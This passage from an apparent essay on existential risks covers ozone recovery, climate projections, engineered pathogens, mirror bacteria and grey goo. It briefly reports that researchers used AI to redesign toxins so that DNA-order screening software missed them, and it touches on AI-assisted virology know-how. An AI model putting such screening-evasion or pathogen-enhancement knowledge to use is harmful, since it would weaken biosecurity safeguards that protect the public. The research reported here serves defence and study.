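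Recovery is slow because the old gases are still in the air. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 international assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. But The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the hole to close in the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research in which two growing sources of pollution delay recovery by up to a decade: space debris and leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials.

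The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather. It was unusually small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to a strong polar vortex, and its scientists say the hole would have been even larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

### How hot the world may become

The world is already about 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialization, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* notes. Each October or November the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' climate plans with their targets. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest projections for 2100:

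| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8 °C |
| Carry out all their climate pledges | 2.6 °C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1 °C |

Projected warming under current policies is the same as a year earlier, but projected warming if countries meet their pledges is higher. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) put the projection with pledges at 2.3 to 2.5 °C. It rose partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, so its pledge no longer counts.

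Warming could exceed these headline figures, partly because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, considered a scenario with a best estimate of 2.7 °C by late this century, close to UNEP's figure for current policies. The 90 percent range for that scenario was 2.1 to 3.5 °C, which leaves roughly a one-in-twenty chance of more than 3.5 °C. Emissions could also be higher than planned. In an IPCC scenario where they keep rising, the best estimate was 3.6 °C and the top of the range was 4.6 °C. Warming could also continue after 2100.

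Some possible abrupt increases in warming lie outside these ranges. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated the low clouds that cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect sunlight. The clouds broke up at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly three times today's level, and the researchers estimated that this would add about 8 °C of warming worldwide. The threshold is uncertain because they extrapolated from a model of a small patch of atmosphere, but the result shows why extending a smooth projection may not be safe.

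### Are extreme outcomes neglected?

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers know far too little about the worst cases. They did not say that climate change will probably end humanity. Their claim was that nobody has studied the possibility well enough to dismiss it, and they gave four reasons to take it seriously:

- Climate change contributed to the collapse of past societies and to mass extinctions.
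- Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Several moderate shocks could combine and spread from one country or system to another.
- A damaged world might be unable to recover from a later catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

Kemp and colleagues note, for example, that about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. If emissions and population both grow strongly, about two billion people could live in such places by 2070, some of them in countries with nuclear weapons. Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

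Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists already study extreme warming a great deal, perhaps too much. For years, thousands of papers used a scenario in which the world burns ever more coal, which now looks implausible. Overstating the danger can also mislead governments and make people despair. Kemp and colleagues answered that high warming remains possible even if coal use does not keep rising, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

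Physical scientists have studied extreme warming, as their heavy use of the coal scenario shows. But most of those papers are about effects such as changes in rainfall, crop yields or sea level, and very few examine whether states would fail or go to war as a result. Kemp and colleagues are right about that gap. It is a good reason to do the research, but it does not make collapse any more likely.

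### Why the oceans will not boil away

The most direct way for warming to kill everyone would be a runaway greenhouse, which probably once happened on Venus. Warm air holds more water vapor, and water vapor traps heat, so warming causes more warming. Normally this process stops, because a hotter planet also radiates more heat into space. But a very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 280 watts per square meter. If a planet absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps heating until its oceans have evaporated.

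The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter. Adding carbon dioxide does not increase the sunlight reaching the Earth, and Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in 2012 that it probably could not start a full runaway greenhouse effect even in principle. The next year Goldblatt and other colleagues found that the margin was thinner than scientists had thought, since a hot, steamy Earth would absorb more sunlight than today's. They still judged that human emissions were probably too small to cause a runaway. The geological record also counts against one, because the Earth was more than 10 °C warmer about 50 million years ago than before industrialization, and its oceans did not boil away. The difficulty of starting a runaway would also be an obstacle for any AI that tried to kill everyone by deliberately heating the planet.

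Heat can kill people with much less warming than it would take to boil the oceans. Humans cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7 °C of global warming, and that at 11 or 12 °C the places where most people live today would become hot and humid enough that a person outdoors could die within hours. Later experiments suggest that the body overheats at somewhat lower temperatures than they assumed. Cooler regions would still be habitable, and this much warming is far above any current projection for 2100.

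### How warming could raise other risks

The stronger argument is that climate change makes other catastrophes more likely. Ord calls anything that does this an existential risk factor, even if it could not kill everyone by itself.

The added risk depends on how much more likely the other catastrophe becomes, and on how likely that catastrophe is to end humanity or ruin its future:

added risk = (chance of war with warming − chance of war without it) × chance that the war is existential

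Suppose that warming raises the chance of a major nuclear war this century from 10 to 12 percent, and that 1 in 100 such wars would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The added risk of permanent ruin is then 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest increase in the chance of war could matter more than the tiny chance of a runaway greenhouse effect.

There is some evidence for such a push. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned eleven experts on climate and conflict, who estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict over the past century. On average, the experts saw a 26 percent chance that about 4 °C of warming would substantially increase the risk. They also thought poverty and weak government had mattered more than climate so far. However, the study dealt with fighting inside countries,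 and a civil war over land or water is very different from a nuclear exchange between great powers.

Climate change is most likely to threaten humanity through food. In 2017 Chuang Zhao and colleagues combined several kinds of study and estimated that each degree of warming cuts the world's maize yield by about 7 percent and its wheat yield by about 6 percent, if farmers do not adapt. Farmers would have decades to change crops, whereas soot from a nuclear war would leave them months. The danger is greater if drought ruins harvests in several exporting countries in the same year and governments respond by banning exports.

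Attempts to fix the climate could create a further hazard. Some researchers propose cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. Seth Baum and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would return within years, when people were least able to cope.

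This standard would make nearly everything an existential risk, since recessions and bad leaders also make war more likely, so the label alone is not very informative. Climate change deserves more attention than most such factors because it affects every country at once and lasts for centuries. But nobody has measured how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.

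### Why ozone was the easier problem

Richard Stolarski, one of the first scientists to study chlorine in the stratosphere, told NASA Earth Observatory that the Montreal Protocol had worked better than expected and that climate negotiators should study it. Negotiators have done so, but ozone loss and climate change differ in ways that diplomacy cannot easily change.

A few chemical companies made the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of them, so governments could regulate a few factories. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and almost every business and household uses them.

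Replacing CFCs was also cheap. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites official estimates that, even if no other country took part, cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A country with that much to gain has little reason to cheat. The ban took hold during the Cold War, although von Neumann had thought a worldwide ban would need a world that had already solved its political problems. The treaty helped by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, by setting up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Scientists were also able to detect cheating. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise around 2013, researchers traced much of the increase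 to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions costs more than phasing out ozone-depleting gases, and most of the benefit from any one country's cuts goes to other countries and later generations. Solar and wind power are now often cheaper than new coal plants, but emissions from steelmaking, aviation and shipping are harder to cut. Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) lists other obstacles, including subsidies, existing pipelines and power stations, and energy crises that lead governments to restart coal plants.

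How quickly the harm became visible also made a difference. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years after the ozone hole was reported, and tightened it once measurements had confirmed the cause. Climate change arrived gradually, and for decades people could mistake it for ordinary bad weather. This explains less of the delay in cutting emissions now that floods, fires and heatwaves are plain to see. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, almost the same as in 2024, but UNEP's lowest pathway requires an 18 percent cut by 2030.

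## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism that people have altered or designed. Natural diseases have killed hundreds of millions of people but seldom destroy a whole species, and some scientists fear that engineering could remove the limits that usually prevent extinction. The most extreme case they describe is mirror bacteria, microbes that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants around the world. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and critics doubt that they could spread in the wild.

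### Why diseases rarely destroy a species

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. Disease rarely wipes out other species either. In 2006 Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty found that disease had contributed to less than 4 percent of known extinctions since 1500.

One reason is that a germ runs out of hosts. An epidemic grows only while each patient infects more than one other person, which gets harder as more people die or become immune. In the standard textbook model, the share of people who never catch the disease, s, is given by:

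s = e^(−R₀(1 − s))

Here R₀ is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 3, about 6 percent of people escape infection, or nearly 500 million today. If R₀ is 15, roughly the figure for measles, only about 2,500 people worldwide escape. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly and nobody stays at home, so in reality more people would escape. But running out of hosts is still weak protection against a very contagious disease, and distance, quarantine and natural resistance matter more.

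Evolution can also make a disease milder. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains were common, because a rabbit that lives longer has more time to infect others. The rabbits also evolved some resistance.

An engineer could in principle combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart, or choose a germ that nobody is immune to. After its release, though, the germ would evolve like any other, and milder strains might take over.

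The exceptions in nature show that a disease needs somewhere else to survive if it is to wipe out a species. A fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and salamanders has probably wiped out about 90 species. It infects hundreds of species and can survive for a while in water, so it can kill the last members of a rare species while living on in hardier ones. A human disease that could live in other animals, or in soil and water, would not die out when few people were left to infect.

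### Weapons programs, accidents and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded the program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. The outbreak didn't spread further because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. States generally want weapons they can aim, and a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it.

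Outbreaks can also start by accident. In 1977 a flu strain almost identical to one from the 1950s appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, probably after a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite a count of roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to high-risk pathogens. Most were accidents, and the true total is probably higher.

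The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any government to wanting mass death for its own sake. In the early 1990s it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but killed no one, despite having plenty of money and several trained scientists. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult then turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its failure with biological weapons is reassuring, but it was only one group, and biology has advanced in the thirty years since.

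### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. Both forms contain the same atoms, but a molecule that fits one may not fit the other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite handedness. Such a bacterium could not evolve from existing life, because all its parts would have to flip at once, so it could come only from a laboratory.

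Researchers at first found the idea of making mirror bacteria attractive. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a project for the US National Science Foundation to support. John Glass, a biologist who attended, later recalled that no immunologist was present. The foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

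Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying the dangers around the same time. In 2022 he described them to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. The group that formed to look for a mistake included Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding and now turned against the project.

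*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's conclusions. Its argument starts from the fact that living things recognize and attack one another mostly through molecules that fit together.

Viruses called phages are the most common cause of death among bacteria. To reproduce, a phage relies on a bacterium to read the phage's genes, which a mirror bacterium could not do. Many single-celled predators of bacteria would also have trouble finding or digesting mirror bacteria.

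The human immune system first detects bacteria through receptors that fit common bacterial molecules. Mirror versions of those molecules would mostly fail to trigger the receptors. Antibodies can in principle bind to almost any shape, which is why the immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first. But to make most antibodies, the body has to cut up the invader's proteins, display the pieces and receive a signal triggered by those receptors. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Cooper and Sweere compare the likely result to rare inherited disorders that disable one of these steps. At least 40 percent of patients with these disorders die, even with aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would interfere with several steps at once.

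Mirror bacteria could be dangerous even without toxins. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.

The main weakness of mirror bacteria would be food, since most natural sugars and amino acids would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on these alone. Soil, fresh water and animal bodies contain enough of them for some growth, so a mirror *E. coli* would probably grow slowly rather than starve.

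Adamala and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They did not predict human extinction, although Esvelt, a co-author, has since spoken of risking humanity's entire future. They thought the ability to make a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. They advised against making one, even with built-in safeguards, because a later user could remove them. They wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

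### Could it survive in the wild?

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on a list of likely harms to humanity. Critics like Ellington think the warning overstates a mirror bacterium's advantages and understates its disadvantages.

At a National Academies workshop, one skeptic presented an experiment in which an ordinary soil bacterium grew far worse on mirror-image sugar and amino acids than on its normal diet, though the speaker called this an extreme example. The speaker also pointed out that some predators swallow whatever bacteria drift past, and that some of the body's antimicrobial molecules work through electric charge, which has no handedness. The tools that ordinary germs use to invade tissue would also fail in mirror form. Experts at a British government roundtable said nobody knew how far this last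 handicap would offset a mirror bacterium's ability to avoid the immune system, according to the Government Office for Science's summary, *Mirror life* (2025).

Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues made the most detailed case against a worldwide invasion in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), which concludes that mirror organisms are "highly unlikely" to become widespread. Their simplest model has natural and mirror microbes competing for one nutrient that both can use. Let α be how efficiently a microbe turns the nutrient into growth and δ its death rate, with n for natural and m for mirror. Natural microbes multiply until the free nutrient falls to δₙ/αₙ, the level at which their births only just replace their deaths. A few mirror microbes arriving at that point will increase if their own births exceed their deaths:

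αₘ × (δₙ/αₙ) > δₘ, or αₘ/αₙ > δₘ/δₙ

A mirror microbe that grows half as efficiently as natural microbes can therefore invade only if it dies less than half as fast. It might well do so if viruses and predators cause most deaths among natural microbes. But handedness gives no protection against cold or drought, so if those cause most deaths, natural microbes will outcompete the slower-growing mirror microbe.

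In *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied that several of the critics' models gave mirror and ordinary microbes the same death rate, which removes the mirror microbe's main advantage. In the models that included predators, the mirror microbe could often invade. They added that viruses, predators and rival microbes often cause most bacterial deaths in places such as surface waters and fertile soils.

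The reply is right about the models, and it weakens the claim that invasion is highly unlikely. But it does not show that invasion is likely, because nobody has measured both sides of the inequality for a realistic mirror bacterium in a real environment. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty without making a mirror bacterium, for instance by feeding mirror nutrients to more kinds of ordinary bacteria and measuring how much their growth suffers.

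The two sides also disagree about timing. Cooper and Sweere think someone could plausibly make mirror bacteria within the next few decades, whereas the British roundtable leaned toward "at least decades away". Chemists can already make mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has assembled a living cell, mirror or ordinary, from nonliving parts.

### What governments and scientific bodies decided

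Ornes reports that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have refused to pay for work leading to them. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

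The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms. Federal agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed rules. The policy does not bind other countries, and stopping work that uses only private money would require a new law. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention depends on cooperation with scientific rivals, especially China.

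Scientists still disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. Adamala would stop before creating mirror ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins, because getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make useful drugs, and thinks a ribosome is still far from a living cell.

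Scientists gave up the project of making mirror bacteria while the danger was still hypothetical, whereas von Neumann expected industrial civilization to accept restraint only after a disaster. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who wrote the warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The project was fairly easy to give up because chemists can make mirror molecules without the bacteria, and no company or army depended on it.

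### What AI adds

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, reported the first working viruses with whole genomes designed by AI. They used Evo, a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, to write variations on a small virus that infects *E. coli*. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Evo's developers had trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

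Designing a pandemic virus would be much harder than designing a virus that kills bacteria. Researchers can see within hours whether a virus kills bacteria in a dish, but they have no comparable test of how a new virus would spread among people. Genome design also does little to help anyone build mirror bacteria, because a mirror bacterium could use the same genetic sequence as an ordinary one. The unsolved steps are in chemistry and cell assembly, where AI could still speed up research.

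AI can also weaken existing safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that this software missed many of them. The updated software caught most of the designs but still missed about 3 percent of those judged most likely to work.

Experts disagree about whether would-be attackers mainly lack ideas or laboratory skill. Those who stress skill point to the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members and traced much of its failure to a lack of hands-on experience, which people usually gain by working beside someone who has it. Others reply that an AI model can now provide the guidance an experienced colleague would. In a 2025 test by the nonprofit SecureBio and others, OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent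 of practical questions about virus experiments correctly, compared with 22 percent for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialties.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to attempt standard biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use AI and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI users and 7 percent of the others finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the AI users did slightly better on most individual tasks.

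This is better evidence than a written test, and it suggests that lack of skill was still the main obstacle for beginners in 2025. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skill and might benefit more from ideas. AI models have also improved greatly since then, and laboratory robots can do some of the handling. In February 2026 OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. The July 2026 US policy leaves most purely computational biology unrestricted, but sets up a group to monitor how AI and biology combine.

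### What would still keep some people alive

To kill everyone, a contagious disease would have to reach people before they could isolate themselves. During the 1918 flu pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and had no flu deaths, while neighboring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. An engineered disease would also have to reach Antarctic stations, ships at sea and isolated peoples, then kill everyone it infected, including anyone with unusual resistance. An engineered pandemic could cause a global catastrophe, and perhaps a collapse without recovery, but it would be very unlikely to kill everyone by itself.

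Quarantine would give much less protection against mirror bacteria established in soil and water. Animals, travelers and ocean currents could carry them to remote islands, where they could survive for years without a human host. They could also infect crops and livestock, so people who avoided infection might go hungry.

Some defenses against mirror bacteria would remain. Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulfonamides, to work, although patients' immune systems would help little and the bacteria could evolve resistance. Antibiotics could not clear whole ecosystems, and Pla-Mauri and colleagues found that they might even help mirror bacteria spread by killing competing natural bacteria. Small groups of people might survive in sealed buildings with filtered air and protected food, especially if the bacteria took years to spread, but nobody has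 shown that such a group could support itself indefinitely.

Mirror bacteria come closer to an extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change if the worst predictions about them are right, because they could multiply without human help and persist where survivors would need to live. The evidence for those predictions is indirect, drawn from mirror molecules, immune disorders and ecological models. Nobody knows how to build a mirror bacterium, which is the strongest protection for now.

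## Self-copying nanomachines and Bill Joy's warning

Bacteria multiply without help, and some engineers have proposed tiny machines that would do the same. In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replication, the ability of an organism, machine or program to make working copies of itself, would make 21st-century technologies a worse threat than nuclear weapons. The best-known example is "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic machines that would consume all living things to make more of itself. Nobody has built such a machine, and Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, later argued that nobody would need to build one.

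### Why copying worried Joy

Joy was himself a technologist who had cofounded the computer company Sun Microsystems and written widely used software. He said his alarm began with a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. Joy then read gloomier forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine might make copies that make further copies, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require neither, so anyone with the right knowledge could use them.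 He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy also expected governments to have less control over the new technologies than over nuclear weapons. State laboratories had developed those weapons, largely in secret, whereas competing companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He concluded that individuals and small groups would soon be able to cause destruction on a scale that had once required a state.

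Self-replication explains how harm could reach everyone, but it helps an attacker only after somebody has made the first working copy, which can be very hard. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks with germs failed even though germs also copy themselves.

To threaten humanity's existence, the copies also have to be deadly. Self-copying computer programs have existed for decades, and Joy thought the worst they could do was take down a network. In 2017 one called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world within hours, stopped ports and factories, and caused about $10 billion in damage. That was worse than Joy's description suggests, but the affected companies rebuilt their systems.

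### Shields, space and relinquishment

Joy rejected two ways to live with these dangers. One was some people's plan to settle space quickly, so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. He objected that most people would have to stay behind, and that the settlers might well take the same problems with them.

Drexler had suggested a shield of defensive nanomachines that would protect the living world much as an immune system protects a body. Joy replied that immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that nobody could guarantee the shield would not attack the living world. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar faults, and that none would be ready in time.

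That left relinquishment, or not developing the dangerous technologies at all. For Joy, this included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. As Joy told it, the United States realized that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer without them. He wanted a similar agreement for the new technologies, with inspections of companies as well as government laboratories, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

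The convention is a weaker model than Joy suggested. It leaves biologists free to pursue the underlying knowledge, and it has no inspectors who might have caught the Soviet Union breaking it. Joy admitted that commercial research would be even harder to check. Douglas Dixon, a journalist who wrote about Joy's lectures that autumn in *Our Technological Future* (2000), found few practical proposals in them beyond relinquishment.

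Kurzweil shared the worry about self-replication but rejected relinquishment as the remedy (*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, 2001). In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argued that relinquishing nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous. They thought a ban would fail and would mainly slow the responsible researchers who might build defenses.

Their objection is strong where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, but it is weak for mirror bacteria, because researchers can work on antibiotics against them without building them. The scientists who gave up trying to build mirror bacteria came closer to relinquishment in Joy's sense than the convention does, since they stopped before anyone knew how to make the bacteria.

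### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

Grey goo is a good test of Joy's argument because nearly all its danger comes from copying. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) imagined an "assembler", a machine smaller than a bacterium that would build things by putting molecules in place with tiny robot arms. If it also carried a computer and a tape of instructions, it could build another assembler. Drexler assumed that the whole machine would contain a billion atoms and could place a million atoms per second. One copy would then take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, close to the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide.

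If every copy immediately starts making copies of its own, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is enough for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

These 69 billion machines would together weigh about a milligram. After another 30 doublings, which would take a little over eight hours, they would weigh more than a tonne. In theory, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

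Drexler knew this could not happen. He imagined the machines floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before then. The calculation holds only if every machine always has the right raw material within reach. In a growing lump, only the machines near the surface could reach new material, so the lump would grow much more slowly than by doubling.

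The calculation also leaves out the machines' need for a source of energy. The chemicals in the bottle serve as fuel, but outside it the machines would have to digest wood, leaves and flesh, or run on sunlight. Building things also gives off heat. Drexler estimated that a sheet of assemblers fast enough to build a slab a meter thick in one day would release enough heat from each square meter to cook hundreds of steaks, and that this heat might ruin the machinery. Freitas and Merkle add that such calculations assume the machines last forever, though real ones would eventually wear out or break.

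Bacteria can double just as quickly, and at that rate they would outweigh the Earth within two days. They never do, because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. The danger of grey goo therefore depends on whether a machine could escape these limits.

### How fast could machines eat the living world?

Soon after Joy's essay came out, Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate those limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He started with a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds, even faster than Drexler's. If nothing else slowed them, its descendants would convert all life on Earth in about two hours.

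Nanomachines drifting on the wind at 10 meters per second would need more than three weeks to reach the far side of the planet. That delay gives some protection against an accident, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 well-spaced sites could cut the time to six hours.

Some ingredients are also scarce. Designs of the time were about 4 to 8 percent sulfur by weight, compared with about 0.2 percent for the human body. Collecting enough sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower, unless engineers found a design that used less.

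The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machine would release 100 million joules. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting them would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become hotter to radiate more. The shortest possible time for the conversion is then:

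t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat released, R the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature in kelvins and S the power of the incoming sunlight. The Stefan-Boltzmann constant σ and the emissivity ε determine how much a surface radiates at a given temperature. The denominator is the extra heat the planet can radiate each second. If the machines warm the Earth by about 4 °C, this is about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times the power humanity uses. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Machines that finished in 12 days would heat the surface to the boiling point of water.

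Freitas concluded that satellites would detect the heat early enough for people to respond. But the defenses he had in mind were mostly other nanomachines, which do not exist either. The heat estimate could also be too high. Drexler had suggested that a nearly perfect process might release only a thousandth as much, in which case the last and largest doubling could, as far as heat is concerned, take as little as 1,000 seconds. Nobody has a design that efficient, and plants are far less efficient even after billions of years of evolution.

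The machines that would give the least warning float in the air and use sunlight to build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapor and nitrogen. Freitas calculated that, ignoring the time they would need to spread, they could block out the sun in two days. Darkness would come three and a half hours after the first 1 percent of dimming, which instruments could detect. Sensitive dust monitors, if installed, might detect the machines sooner. As a remedy, he proposed launching 88 kilograms of net-carrying nanorobots from each of a million sites.

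Freitas thought it "highly unlikely" that machines able to consume the living world would arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design, whereas Joy had feared that a simple laboratory accident might be enough. Freitas still called for an immediate international moratorium on building nonbiological machines that forage and copy themselves, which is a limited form of relinquishment.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

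All of these calculations assume that assemblers can work. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought they could not. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their exchange of letters.

Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules in the right position and let them react, much as enzymes do in living cells.

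Smalley responded to the comparison by pointing out that the enzymes we know of work in water and cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Assemblers that depended on enzymes could therefore build little beyond the materials of living things, and for any other kind Drexler would have to explain a chemistry that nobody had mastered. Drexler answered that conveyors and mechanical arms could replace water by bringing molecules together in exactly the right place and keeping them away from everything else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

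Drexler had the better argument about fingers, but Smalley's point about the list of reactions was serious, and only experiments could answer it. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, so mechanical force can make and break chosen bonds. That is still very far from a machine that builds all its own parts. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually be able to make, or how fast.

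Smalley's argument would not rule out every self-copying machine, since a living cell is one. It suggests that any such machine would have to resemble life and share many of its weaknesses. The closest thing to grey goo that scientists now take seriously is itself a living cell, the mirror bacterium.

By this time Drexler had abandoned free-living assemblers as a way to manufacture things and instead proposed "nanofactories", desktop machines with fixed arms and conveyors. A nanofactory could make the parts for another, so they could still multiply quickly, but none could move away and feed on leaves. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that systems that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient, and that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues. If he is right, manufacturers have no reason to build free-living assemblers, which makes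 an accident much less likely but would not stop someone who wanted to build a weapon.

### Did Joy forget about society?

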